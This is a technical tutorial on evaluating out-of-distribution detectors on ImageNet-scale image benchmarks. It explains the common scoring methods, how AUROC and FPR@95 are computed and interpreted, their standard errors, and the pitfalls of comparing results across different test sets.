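# Benchmarking out-of-distribution detectors on large image datasets: protocols, AUROC and fair comparison

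## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying, while a trained model is in use, inputs that fall outside the kind of data it was trained to handle. In image classification, a detector usually gives each image a score, which should be high if the image shows one of the classifier's fixed set of classes and low if it shows something else. Most large-scale work uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation images that researchers use for testing.

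*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that fits none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The photograph is in ImageNet's own validation set, labelled "electric ray". A classifier trained on ImageNet cannot answer "none of these", because its last step turns 1,000 raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one, and some class always has the highest probability. A good detector would give the barb a low score, and the system could then withhold the label or pass the picture to a person.

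### In, out, and close to the border

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the data or classes that the model is meant to handle. On ImageNet benchmarks, an image is ID if it shows an object from one of the 1,000 classes. On most of these benchmarks, an image that shows no such object is out-of-distribution (OOD).

That is narrower than the word "distribution" suggests, because two things can change between training and use. A semantic shift changes what the image shows, as with the barb. A covariate shift changes how known classes look, through blur, style or a different camera. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark and code library covering 40 detection methods, counts a blurry dog as ID because a person sorting dogs from cars would still call it a dog. Under that rule, a detector that rejects the blurry dog has made a mistake, even though the picture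 comes from a different distribution.

OOD images are also divided into near-OOD images, which closely resemble ID classes, and far-OOD images, which clearly do not, but benchmarks draw the line in different places. In *OpenOOD*, the 2022 first version of the same library, Yang, Wang and colleagues defined near-OOD sets as those that differ from the ID data only in what they show, and far-OOD sets as those that also look obviously different. Version 1.5 dropped this definition for ImageNet because it is hard to say what counts as semantically close to 1,000 varied classes. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, which moved iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, from near to far. Near-OOD results on ImageNet therefore come from different images in the two versions. Version 1.5 also reports that near-OOD detection on ImageNet is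 harder than far-OOD detection, but this is partly because the sets were sorted by difficulty.

### What the detectors compute

Most detectors on these benchmarks are classifier-based and post-hoc. They take a network already trained on the ID labels, called the backbone, and compute a score from quantities inside it without retraining it. For an image $x$, the backbone's second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called the feature vector, $h(x)$. The last layer turns the features into one raw output per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, with $C = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The scores below differ mainly in which of these quantities they use. Here, a higher score always means "more in-distribution", but some papers, including OpenOOD v1.5, use the opposite sign.

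The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its own answer:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed skipping the softmax and taking the largest logit as it stands:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_i f_i(x)$$

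The energy score uses all the logits at once. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, after the change of sign that makes high values mean ID, as

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature that can simply be set to 1. This sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the energy score usually lies close to the largest logit.

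The three scores are tied together. At $T = 1$, as Liu and colleagues show,

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the signal a detector needs. Suppose a photograph of a dog that could be either of two similar breeds gets a logit of 12 for both and 0 for the other 998 classes, while a picture of something outside ImageNet gets 8 for one class and 0 for the other 999. The maximum softmax probability is 0.50 for the dog and 0.75 for the other picture, so it wrongly ranks the dog as more likely to be OOD. The largest logit (12 against 8) and the energy score (12.7 against 8.3) rank the two images correctly.

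The Mahalanobis score ignores the logits and works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of the training images in each class, and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, for the spread around those means. The score is minus the squared distance to the closest class mean:

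$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h(x) - \hat\mu_c\big)^{\top} \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x) - \hat\mu_c\big)$$

The inverse covariance rescales the distance so that a deviation counts for less in directions where features vary a lot. Computing the class means requires the training labels again, after the backbone has been trained on them.

The nearest-neighbour score does without class means. It compares the image with stored features of individual training images and takes minus the distance to the $k$-th closest one, $x_{(k)}$:

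$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

A nearest-neighbour detector needs no labels beyond those used to train the backbone, but it has to store the training features and search them for every new image.

ViM combines features and logits into one score. It finds the principal space of the training features, the directions in which they vary most. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside this space is the residual. A long residual and small logits are both evidence that the image is OOD.

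Likelihood-based detectors fit a probability density to ID data and score an image by that density or a corrected version of it. Zhang and colleagues left them out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the benchmark assumes a classifier and because they knew of no such method shown to scale to ImageNet-sized data.

### One benchmark run

To test the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-1K with a trained backbone, a researcher first chooses the in-distribution test images. Training images are unsuitable because a network tends to be more confident on images it has learned from. Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images for testing and keep the remaining 5,000 for choosing a detector's settings.

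Then she takes one OOD set, for instance the 5,879 hand-picked images of NINCO. She resizes every image from both sources in the same way, runs it through the same backbone, and gets one score per image. The 45,000 ID scores should be high and the 5,879 OOD scores should be low. Histograms of the two groups nearly always overlap, and the rest of the procedure measures how much. The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

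A system in use needs a threshold to decide whether each image is ID or OOD. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) calls an image ID if $S(x) \geq \gamma$ and OOD otherwise, with $\gamma$ set so that a high share of ID images, typically 95%, pass. At 95%, 42,750 of 45,000 ID images are accepted. The second common figure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD images that also pass at that threshold. OOD images are not used to set $\gamma$, and should not be, because nobody running a real system has a sample of the OOD images that will turn up.

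She repeats this with each of the other OOD sets, reusing the ID scores, and then averages the AUROCs. Zhang and colleagues average separately within the near-OOD and far-OOD groups. Huang and Li take a single average over four sets: iNaturalist plants, two collections of scene photographs (SUN and Places), and close-ups of textures. For the maximum softmax probability, their AUROCs on these sets were 87.59%, 78.34%, 76.76% and 74.45%, an average of 79.29%.

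That average depends on which test sets are included and how they are weighted. Each set counts equally, though the texture set has 5,640 images and the others have 10,000 each. SUN and Places cover similar subjects, so scenes account for half of the average. The average can also hide a change in which detector does better. In the same experiments, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of only 62.02%, and its AUROC on the iNaturalist plants was 46.33%, which is below chance. On textures, however, it accepted 52.23% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold, compared with 82.73% for the maximum softmax probability. Choosing a detector by its average AUROC would therefore have been a mistake for someone who expected mostly texture-like anomalies.

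### From small images to ImageNet

The form of this test goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They took a trained classifier, used its ordinary test set as the ID images, and took OOD images from other datasets or random noise. They scored each image by the classifier's maximum softmax probability. They argued that accuracy was a poor measure because a detector can do well by always guessing the larger group, so they reported AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve.

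The datasets were small. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32×32-pixel colour images, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of images the same size, and MNIST consists of handwritten digits. AUROC was 95% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for CIFAR-100 with scene photographs as the OOD set, and 85% for MNIST with typeface characters as the OOD set.

One of their results shows why a benchmark compares scores instead of taking them at face value. The MNIST classifier's average confidence on pure Gaussian noise was 91%, which makes no sense as a probability. The AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 90%, because real digits mostly got even higher confidence.

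Later papers kept the same form of test and, for years, mostly kept the small images too. By 2022, Yang and colleagues were complaining that scores on some benchmarks exceeded 99%, where a gain from 99.2% to 99.4% means little. A more serious problem was that small tests hid differences between detectors. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.08% for the maximum softmax probability and 90.22% for the maximum logit, a difference too small to count as an advance. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 backbone, the maximum logit was ahead by 2 points on LSUN scenes, 4 on Places365 scenes and 7 on textures.

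They give the same explanation as in the invented dog example. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly overlap, but many ImageNet classes look alike, so a classifier spreads its probability over several of them. An ordinary ID photograph then gets low confidence only because its exact class is hard to determine.

Huang and Li tested the effect of class count by training classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet classes, with 700 training images per class. They used the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. As the number of classes rose from 50 to 1,000, average FPR@95 rose from 17.34% to 76.94%. A shortage of data cannot explain the rise, because the 1,000-class classifier trained on twenty times as many images as the 50-class classifier.

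The order of the detectors changes with scale as well. These are AUROC figures, in percent, from Zhang and colleagues for the six scores described above:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
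| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 72.08 | 92.68 |

The nearest-neighbour score is the best of the six scores on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, but the second worst for ImageNet. ViM is the best on far-OOD images for both datasets. The backbone also differs between the datasets (a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet), so the images don't account for all of the changes in ranking.

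The table also lets us check the argument for energy over softmax. The algebra is sound, and energy scores about four points higher on far-OOD ImageNet images. On near-OOD images the two are about equal, since a half-point difference in either direction means little when the ImageNet figures come from a single trained network. The information softmax discards seems to matter less when the OOD images look like ID classes.

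The Mahalanobis score fell the furthest. Lee and colleagues had reported that, with CIFAR-100 as ID and scenes as OOD, their full method rejected 90.9% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold, against 45.6% for the best earlier detector. On ImageNet, the basic score came last of the six. That result has not held either. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight backbones, with the barb and 654 similar images as the OOD set. A Mahalanobis variant that first scales features to unit length had the best FPR@95 on six of the eight backbones. Its margins over the runner-up were small, but rankings from 2021 or 2023 are clearly specific to the backbones of their time.

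Saturation has continued after the move to ImageNet. With the strongest classifier in that study, the best detector for each set accepted only 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants as ID, but 65.0% of the images in the set that includes the barb.

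## AUROC: what it measures and what it leaves out

A stricter threshold makes a detector reject more ID images and accept fewer OOD ones. A comparison at a single threshold therefore depends on both the quality of the scores and the choice of threshold. AUROC removes the dependence on that choice by combining the results at every threshold.

### From a moving threshold to an area

In a hypothetical test of nine images, the five ID images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and the four OOD images score 0.85, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. We start with a threshold above 0.95, so that the detector accepts nothing, and lower it past one image at a time. After each step, we record the true positive rate (the share of ID images accepted) and the false positive rate (the share of OOD images accepted).

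| Score just passed | Image | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | ID | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | ID | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | OOD | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | ID | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | ID | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | OOD | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | ID | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | OOD | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | OOD | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis). With five ID images and four OOD images, each accepted ID image moves the curve up by one fifth, and each accepted OOD image moves it right by one quarter. A perfect detector accepts every ID image before the first OOD image, so its curve goes straight up and then straight across, and the area under it is 1.

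In the example, the area consists of four columns, one for each OOD image, each 0.25 wide. Their heights are 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, so the area is 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.80.

### Why the area is a share of pairs

The height of a column is the share of ID images that score higher than its OOD image, and so are accepted before it. Two of the five ID images score higher than the OOD image at 0.85, so its column is 0.4 high. The average height over all OOD images is the share of ID–OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher.

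Counting the pairs directly gives the same result. The ID images at 0.95 and 0.90 each outscore all four OOD images, those at 0.80 and 0.60 each outscore three, and the one at 0.40 outscores two. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 16 of 20 pairs, or 0.80.

The argument also works for whole distributions. Write $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ for the scores of a random ID image and a random OOD image, and $f_{\text{out}}$ for the density of the OOD scores. As the threshold $t$ falls, the curve moves right by $f_{\text{out}}(t)\,dt$ at height $P(S_{\text{in}} > t)$, so

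$$\text{AUROC} = \int P(S_{\text{in}} > t)\, f_{\text{out}}(t)\, dt = P(S_{\text{in}} > S_{\text{out}})$$

A tie counts as half a pair. If the ID image at 0.40 had scored 0.50 instead, it would have tied with an OOD image. The threshold would have passed both images at once, so the curve would have moved diagonally, and the triangle under that diagonal step would have had half the area of a full pair. The count would have been 16.5 of 20, giving an AUROC of 0.825.

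Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists and pointed out that statisticians already knew the quantity as the Wilcoxon statistic. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. The link also makes computation faster. A test with 45,000 ID images and the 5,879 images of NINCO has about 265 million pairs, but software can count the correct ones by sorting the scores instead of comparing every pair. In the small example, the ID images have ranks 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 from the bottom, which sum to 31. Subtracting the lowest possible sum, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, leaves the 16 correct pairs.

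### What follows from counting pairs

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged. A Mahalanobis detector has the same AUROC whether it uses the distance or its square, as does a softmax detector whether it uses the probability or its logarithm.

Dividing all the logits by a temperature before the softmax can change the order of the images, even though it looks like simple rescaling. In the earlier invented example, the ambiguous dog had a maximum softmax probability of 0.50 and the picture from outside ImageNet had 0.75. At a temperature of 10, the values are 0.0033 and 0.0022, so the dog now scores higher. Rounding can also create ties among the most confident images, because half-precision arithmetic turns every probability above about 0.9998 into exactly 1.

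Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticize AUROC for depending only on the order of the scores. They simulated detectors with the same AUROC but very different score histograms. Two had a perfect AUROC, but one had a wide gap between the ID and OOD scores and the other had almost none. They argue that a user should prefer the wide gap because it leaves room for an imprecise threshold, and they propose a metric that rewards it. They acknowledge, however, that their metric changes when someone transforms the scores. A researcher could widen the gap by stretching that part of the scale without changing which images the detector can separate. The size of the gap therefore means little unless something outside the detector fixes the scale. They are right, though, that AUROC doesn't help a user find a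 threshold.

AUROC also does not depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images. If every OOD image appeared ten times, the count would go from 16 of 20 pairs to 160 of 200, and AUROC would still be 0.80. The ratio matters a great deal in practice, because when OOD images are rare, most of the images a detector rejects may be ID.

A detector that assigns random scores has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and one that gives every image the same score gets exactly 0.5 because each tie counts as half. But an AUROC of 0.5 does not imply that the scores are random or constant. If half the OOD images score above all the ID images and the other half score below them, AUROC is 0.5 even though the two groups' scores do not overlap.

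An AUROC above 0.5 also doesn't prove that a detector is picking up the difference the test is meant to measure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) covers detectors that monitor software agents for anomalies during a task. As a check, it labelled the later part of each anomaly-free recording as anomalous. One detector still had an AUROC of 0.812, presumably because its scores drift as a task goes on. With images, a difference in compression or resizing between the ID and OOD files could have the same effect.

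An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed and OOD images tend to score higher than ID images. Hand (2009) notes in *Measuring classifier performance* that swapping the two predictions then gives an area above 0.5. The swap is harmless for an ordinary two-class classifier, because its developer has labelled examples of both classes and can find the right direction before the test. But the developer of an OOD detector normally has only ID images, so flipping the sign of the score after a bad result uses knowledge of the test set.

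In Huang and Li's experiments, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 46.33% on iNaturalist plants. Flipping the score's sign for that set alone would raise its AUROC to 53.67% and the four-set average from 62.0% to 63.9%. But in real use, nobody knows in advance which kind of OOD image will come, and flipping the sign for all four sets would lower the average to 38.0%.

Flipping the sign of the scores is legitimate if the positive and negative labels are also swapped. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats OOD as the positive class and counts the pairs in which the OOD input has the higher score. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that making both changes leaves AUROC the same, because $P(S_{\text{in}} > S_{\text{out}}) = P(-S_{\text{out}} > -S_{\text{in}})$. Other metrics, including FPR@95, change with the choice of positive class.

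### Normal scores, and gains near 1.0

If both groups of scores are normally distributed, AUROC has a simple formula. Let the ID scores have mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and the OOD scores $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. The difference $S_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{out}}$ is then normal too. Its mean is the difference of the means and its variance is the sum of the variances. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

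$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It flattens as it approaches 1, so each further point of AUROC requires a larger increase in separation. The table applies when both groups have the same standard deviation.

| AUROC | Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Pairs in the wrong order, per 1,000 |
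|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 1 |

Raising AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 0.62 standard deviations of extra separation, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 1.08, even though the second gain is less than one point.

This complicates the complaint by Yang and colleagues that a gain from 99.2% to 99.4% means little. Under the normal formula, that gain takes as much extra separation as going from 80.0% to 82.8%, and it removes a quarter of the wrongly ordered pairs. But it changes only 2 pairs in 1,000, and mistakes in the test set can easily affect more than that. If 1% of the images in an OOD set actually show ID classes and score like other ID images, a detector that is otherwise perfect has an expected AUROC of 99.5%. Small gains near the top of the scale can be real improvements,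 but measuring them reliably requires a very clean test set.

Real scores are often far from normal. Softmax probabilities, for example, often cluster just below 1. Because AUROC depends only on order, the formula still works if the same increasing transformation would make both groups normal. Hanley and McNeil reported that data from perception experiments and medical imaging fit this assumption reasonably well, but OOD scores may not.

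### The standard error, and detectors tested on the same images

A finite test set gives only an estimate of AUROC. The pairs are not independent, because each image appears in many of them, so 265 million pairs are worth much less than 265 million separate observations. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_{\text{in}}$ ID images and $n_{\text{out}}$ OOD images, Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as

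$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_{\text{in}}-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_{\text{out}}-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random ID images both outscore the same OOD image, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one ID image outscores two random OOD images. If the scores follow exponential distributions, $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, so the formula depends only on the AUROC $A$ and the two sample sizes.

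For the nine images, the standard error is 0.155. A 95% interval of roughly two standard errors on each side would run from about 0.50 to above 1, so the test provides little evidence that the detector is better than chance. With 45,000 ID images, 5,879 OOD images and the same AUROC, the standard error is 0.0025.

The exponential shortcut has a drawback when the groups differ this much in size. Treating OOD as the positive class swaps the roles of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ and raises the second figure to 0.36 points, although nothing about the detector or the images has changed. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, avoid the problem by making no assumption about the distributions. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) sets out their variance for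 a single curve as a sum of two terms:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{n_{\text{in}}} + \frac{\operatorname{var}(W)}{n_{\text{out}}}$$

$V$ is the share of OOD images that a given ID image outscores, and $W$ is the share of ID images that outscore a given OOD image. In the example, $V$ is 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 for the five ID images, and $W$ is 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 1 for the four OOD images. The standard error of the AUROC is 0.17.

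A rougher approximation, which appears in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013), makes it easier to see what matters:

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{A(1-A)}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

The smaller group contributes most of the sum. The set that contains the barb has 655 OOD images. At an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error for a set of that size is 0.79 points with 45,000 ID images and would still be 0.78 with an unlimited number. The factor $A(1-A)$ also makes the error shrink as the AUROC approaches 1. With the 5,879 images of NINCO, the error is 0.28 points at an AUROC of 0.80 and 0.07 at 0.99.

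These formulas describe one detector at a time, and a benchmark compares several on the same images. A dark, cluttered ID photograph is likely to get a low score from two similar detectors, so a test set that happens to contain many such photographs lowers both AUROCs. The two errors are correlated, and much of the shared part cancels when a researcher subtracts one AUROC from the other. With a correlation of $r$ between the two estimates,

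$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

Suppose two detectors' AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.28 points and one leads by 0.5 points. If a researcher wrongly treats the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.40 points and the lead could easily be luck. If the results have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.13 points and the lead is about four standard errors. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap can therefore miss a clear difference.

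*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) corrects for the correlation between two AUROCs measured on the same cases, assuming normal scores. DeLong and colleagues' method estimates the correlation directly from the images' scores. A researcher can also use a bootstrap, drawing images at random with replacement, keeping both detectors' scores for each image together, and recalculating the difference in AUROC thousands of times.

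All of this covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images. If the results come from a single trained backbone, adding test images can't show whether the detectors would keep the same order after retraining. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the equivalent problem by resampling whole trained agents, because episodes from one agent share its behaviour and treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty. For ImageNet, this would mean resampling over several trained backbones, which takes far more compute than resampling images.

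### Hand's objection and the reply

AUROC can be misleading when two ROC curves cross. For example, two detectors with normally distributed scores can both have an AUROC of 0.90 when the ID scores have a standard deviation of 1 for both, but the OOD scores have a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the first accepts 43% of OOD images and the second only 27%. At the threshold that accepts half the ID images, the first does better, accepting 3.5% of OOD images compared with 7.6% for the second. Crossing is common in practice. Hand cites a comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of ten datasets.

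Hand's main objection goes further. He starts from the cost of mistakes. Let $c$, between 0 and 1, be the relative cost of rejecting an ID image, and $1-c$ the cost of accepting an OOD image. If a share $\pi_{\text{in}}$ of all images is ID and a share $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is OOD, the expected loss at threshold $t$ is

$$L(t, c) = c\,\pi_{\text{in}}\,P(S_{\text{in}} \leq t) + (1-c)\,\pi_{\text{out}}\,P(S_{\text{out}} > t)$$

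For each value of $c$, there is a threshold $T$ that makes this loss as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c = \frac{\pi_{\text{out}} f_{\text{out}}(T)}{\pi_{\text{in}} f_{\text{in}}(T) + \pi_{\text{out}} f_{\text{out}}(T)}$$

The right-hand side is the proportion of OOD images among all images that score exactly $T$. Since nobody knows $c$ in advance, Hand averages the smallest loss over a range of possible values. He shows that if the thresholds $T$ follow the distribution of the pooled ID and OOD scores, the average is $2\pi_{\text{in}}\pi_{\text{out}}(1-\text{AUROC})$.

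AUROC is therefore equivalent to an average loss, but the weight on each value of $c$ depends on the detector's own scores. A sharp detector gives most images scores at which nearly all images are ID or nearly all are OOD, so most of the weight falls on values of $c$ for which one kind of mistake hardly matters. A weak detector puts most of the weight on values of $c$ close to the overall share of OOD images. Hand calls this incoherent because the relative seriousness of the two mistakes depends on the problem, not on the detector being tested. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

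His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector. By default, the weight is highest at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. Unlike AUROC, the H measure depends on the shares of ID and OOD images. On an ImageNet benchmark, those shares depend on which datasets the organisers happened to combine, so they would have to agree on a ratio before using the H measure.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that users always find the best threshold for their costs. They drop that assumption. In their version, the user picks a random image from the pooled test set and takes its score as the threshold, while the costs vary uniformly and independently of the threshold. With equal weight on the two groups, the expected loss is

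$$\frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

The distribution of costs is now the same for every detector, and a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. But the average includes some very poor thresholds, so even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 1/4. For the nine images, there are ten places to put a threshold, including above and below all the scores. The average of the two error rates is 0.225 at the best threshold, but 0.365 when averaged over all ten.

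Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, object that even without costs, drawing thresholds from the pooled scores means using different thresholds for different classifiers, once each score is expressed as a probability. They accept AUROC where an outside constraint fixes the proportion of cases to select, as when a clinic can examine only so many patients. But AUROC then gives equal weight to every proportion from 0% to 100%, which they think is seldom appropriate.

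That exception is close to how people use OOD detectors, since they usually set the threshold to accept a chosen share of ID images, regardless of the detector. As the mean of the $V$ values above shows, AUROC is also the average proportion of OOD images rejected when every ID acceptance rate from 0% to 100% has equal weight. This interpretation weights all detectors alike, which largely answers Hand's charge of incoherence. The weights still match practice poorly, because half the total weight goes to thresholds that reject more than half of all ID images. AUROC's use as a measure of ranking was never in dispute, as Flach and colleagues also point out.

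### Why AUROCs from different test sets cannot be ranked

AUROC depends on the ID and OOD sets as well as the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept the MNIST classifier, the score and the set of digits fixed, and changed only the OOD images. AUROC was 99% for uniform noise, 96% for handwritten characters and 85% for typeface characters. If three papers had each reported one of these figures under a different detector name, readers might have concluded that the detectors differed greatly in quality, even though they were the same.

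Changing the OOD set can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data: ODIN, which adjusts the softmax and slightly alters each image, and SNGP, which trains a network to preserve distances between inputs. The two use different networks, so this is a comparison of whole systems.

| OOD set | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
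| Tiny ImageNet | 99.11 | 97.38 |
| LSUN scenes | 97.89 | 99.09 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.90 | 99.06 |

ODIN's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet matches SNGP's on house numbers, but when both are tested on house numbers, ODIN scores nine points lower.

Merging the OOD sets does not solve this, because it only changes how much each set counts. With the ID images fixed, the AUROC for a merged set is exactly the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images in each set. For the maximum softmax probability in Huang and Li's experiments, merging the four sets gives an AUROC of 79.9%, compared with an unweighted average of 79.3%.

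AUROC also depends on the ID set. A classifier trained on 50 classes and one trained on 1,000 have different ID images and different classes to confuse, so their AUROCs describe different tasks even if the OOD images are identical. In the related task of detecting a classifier's own mistakes, the test set can change between methods within a single study. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method that alters the classifier also alters which images the classifier gets wrong. A method that makes the classifier less accurate may add mistakes that are easy to detect, which can raise the method's AUROC.

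## Error rates at a threshold, rare anomalies and the classifier's own mistakes

AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no user would choose. FPR@95 is the share of OOD images accepted at just one, the threshold $\gamma$ that 95% of the ID images reach:

$$\text{FPR@95} = P(S_{\text{out}} \geq \gamma), \quad \text{where } P(S_{\text{in}} \geq \gamma) = 0.95$$

A lower false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is better, and a detector with random scores gets 95%. The threshold depends on the lowest-scoring in-distribution (ID) images, so reordering the 95% that pass doesn't change the result.

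### One AUROC, three error rates

The rows below add a third detector to the earlier pair. All three have normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.90, and their ID scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of OOD scores | Distance between the means | AUROC | OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images pass | ID images rejected when 95% of OOD images are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
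| 2 | 2.87 | 0.90 | 27% | 66% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.90 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.90 | 66% | 27% |

The threshold for FPR@95 (fourth column) lies 1.64 standard deviations below the ID mean. When the OOD scores are widely spread, their mean is far below the threshold and most OOD images score below it. When the spread is narrow, a mean only 1.43 standard deviations below the ID mean gives the same AUROC, but more than half of the OOD images score above the threshold.

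AUROC and FPR@95 also diverge on real benchmarks. With the strongest classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the best AUROC was 84.2% on their 655 images and 83.3% on the 50,000 images of IN1k-OOD, so the two sets look about equally hard by that metric. But the best FPR@95 was 65.0% on the first set and 48.2% on the second. On six of their eight backbones, the detector with the best FPR@95 on the 655 images did not also have the best AUROC.

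### Two metrics under one name

In the last column of the table, OOD is the positive class, so the "true positive rate" is the share of OOD images caught and the "false positive rate" is the share of ID images rejected. Many authors also call this version FPR@95. In the nine-image example, accepting at least 95% of the five ID images means accepting all of them, which lets in two of the four OOD images, or 50%. Catching at least 95% of the OOD images means catching all four, which rejects three of the five ID images, or 60%.

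The two versions of OpenOOD define the positive class differently. Yang and colleagues treat ID images as positive, while Zhang and colleagues, in version 1.5, treat OOD images as positive, following Hendrycks and Gimpel and a wider convention in machine learning. By that definition, an FPR@95 from version 1.5 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. It is not comparable with figures from Huang and Li or from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who fix the share of ID images accepted.

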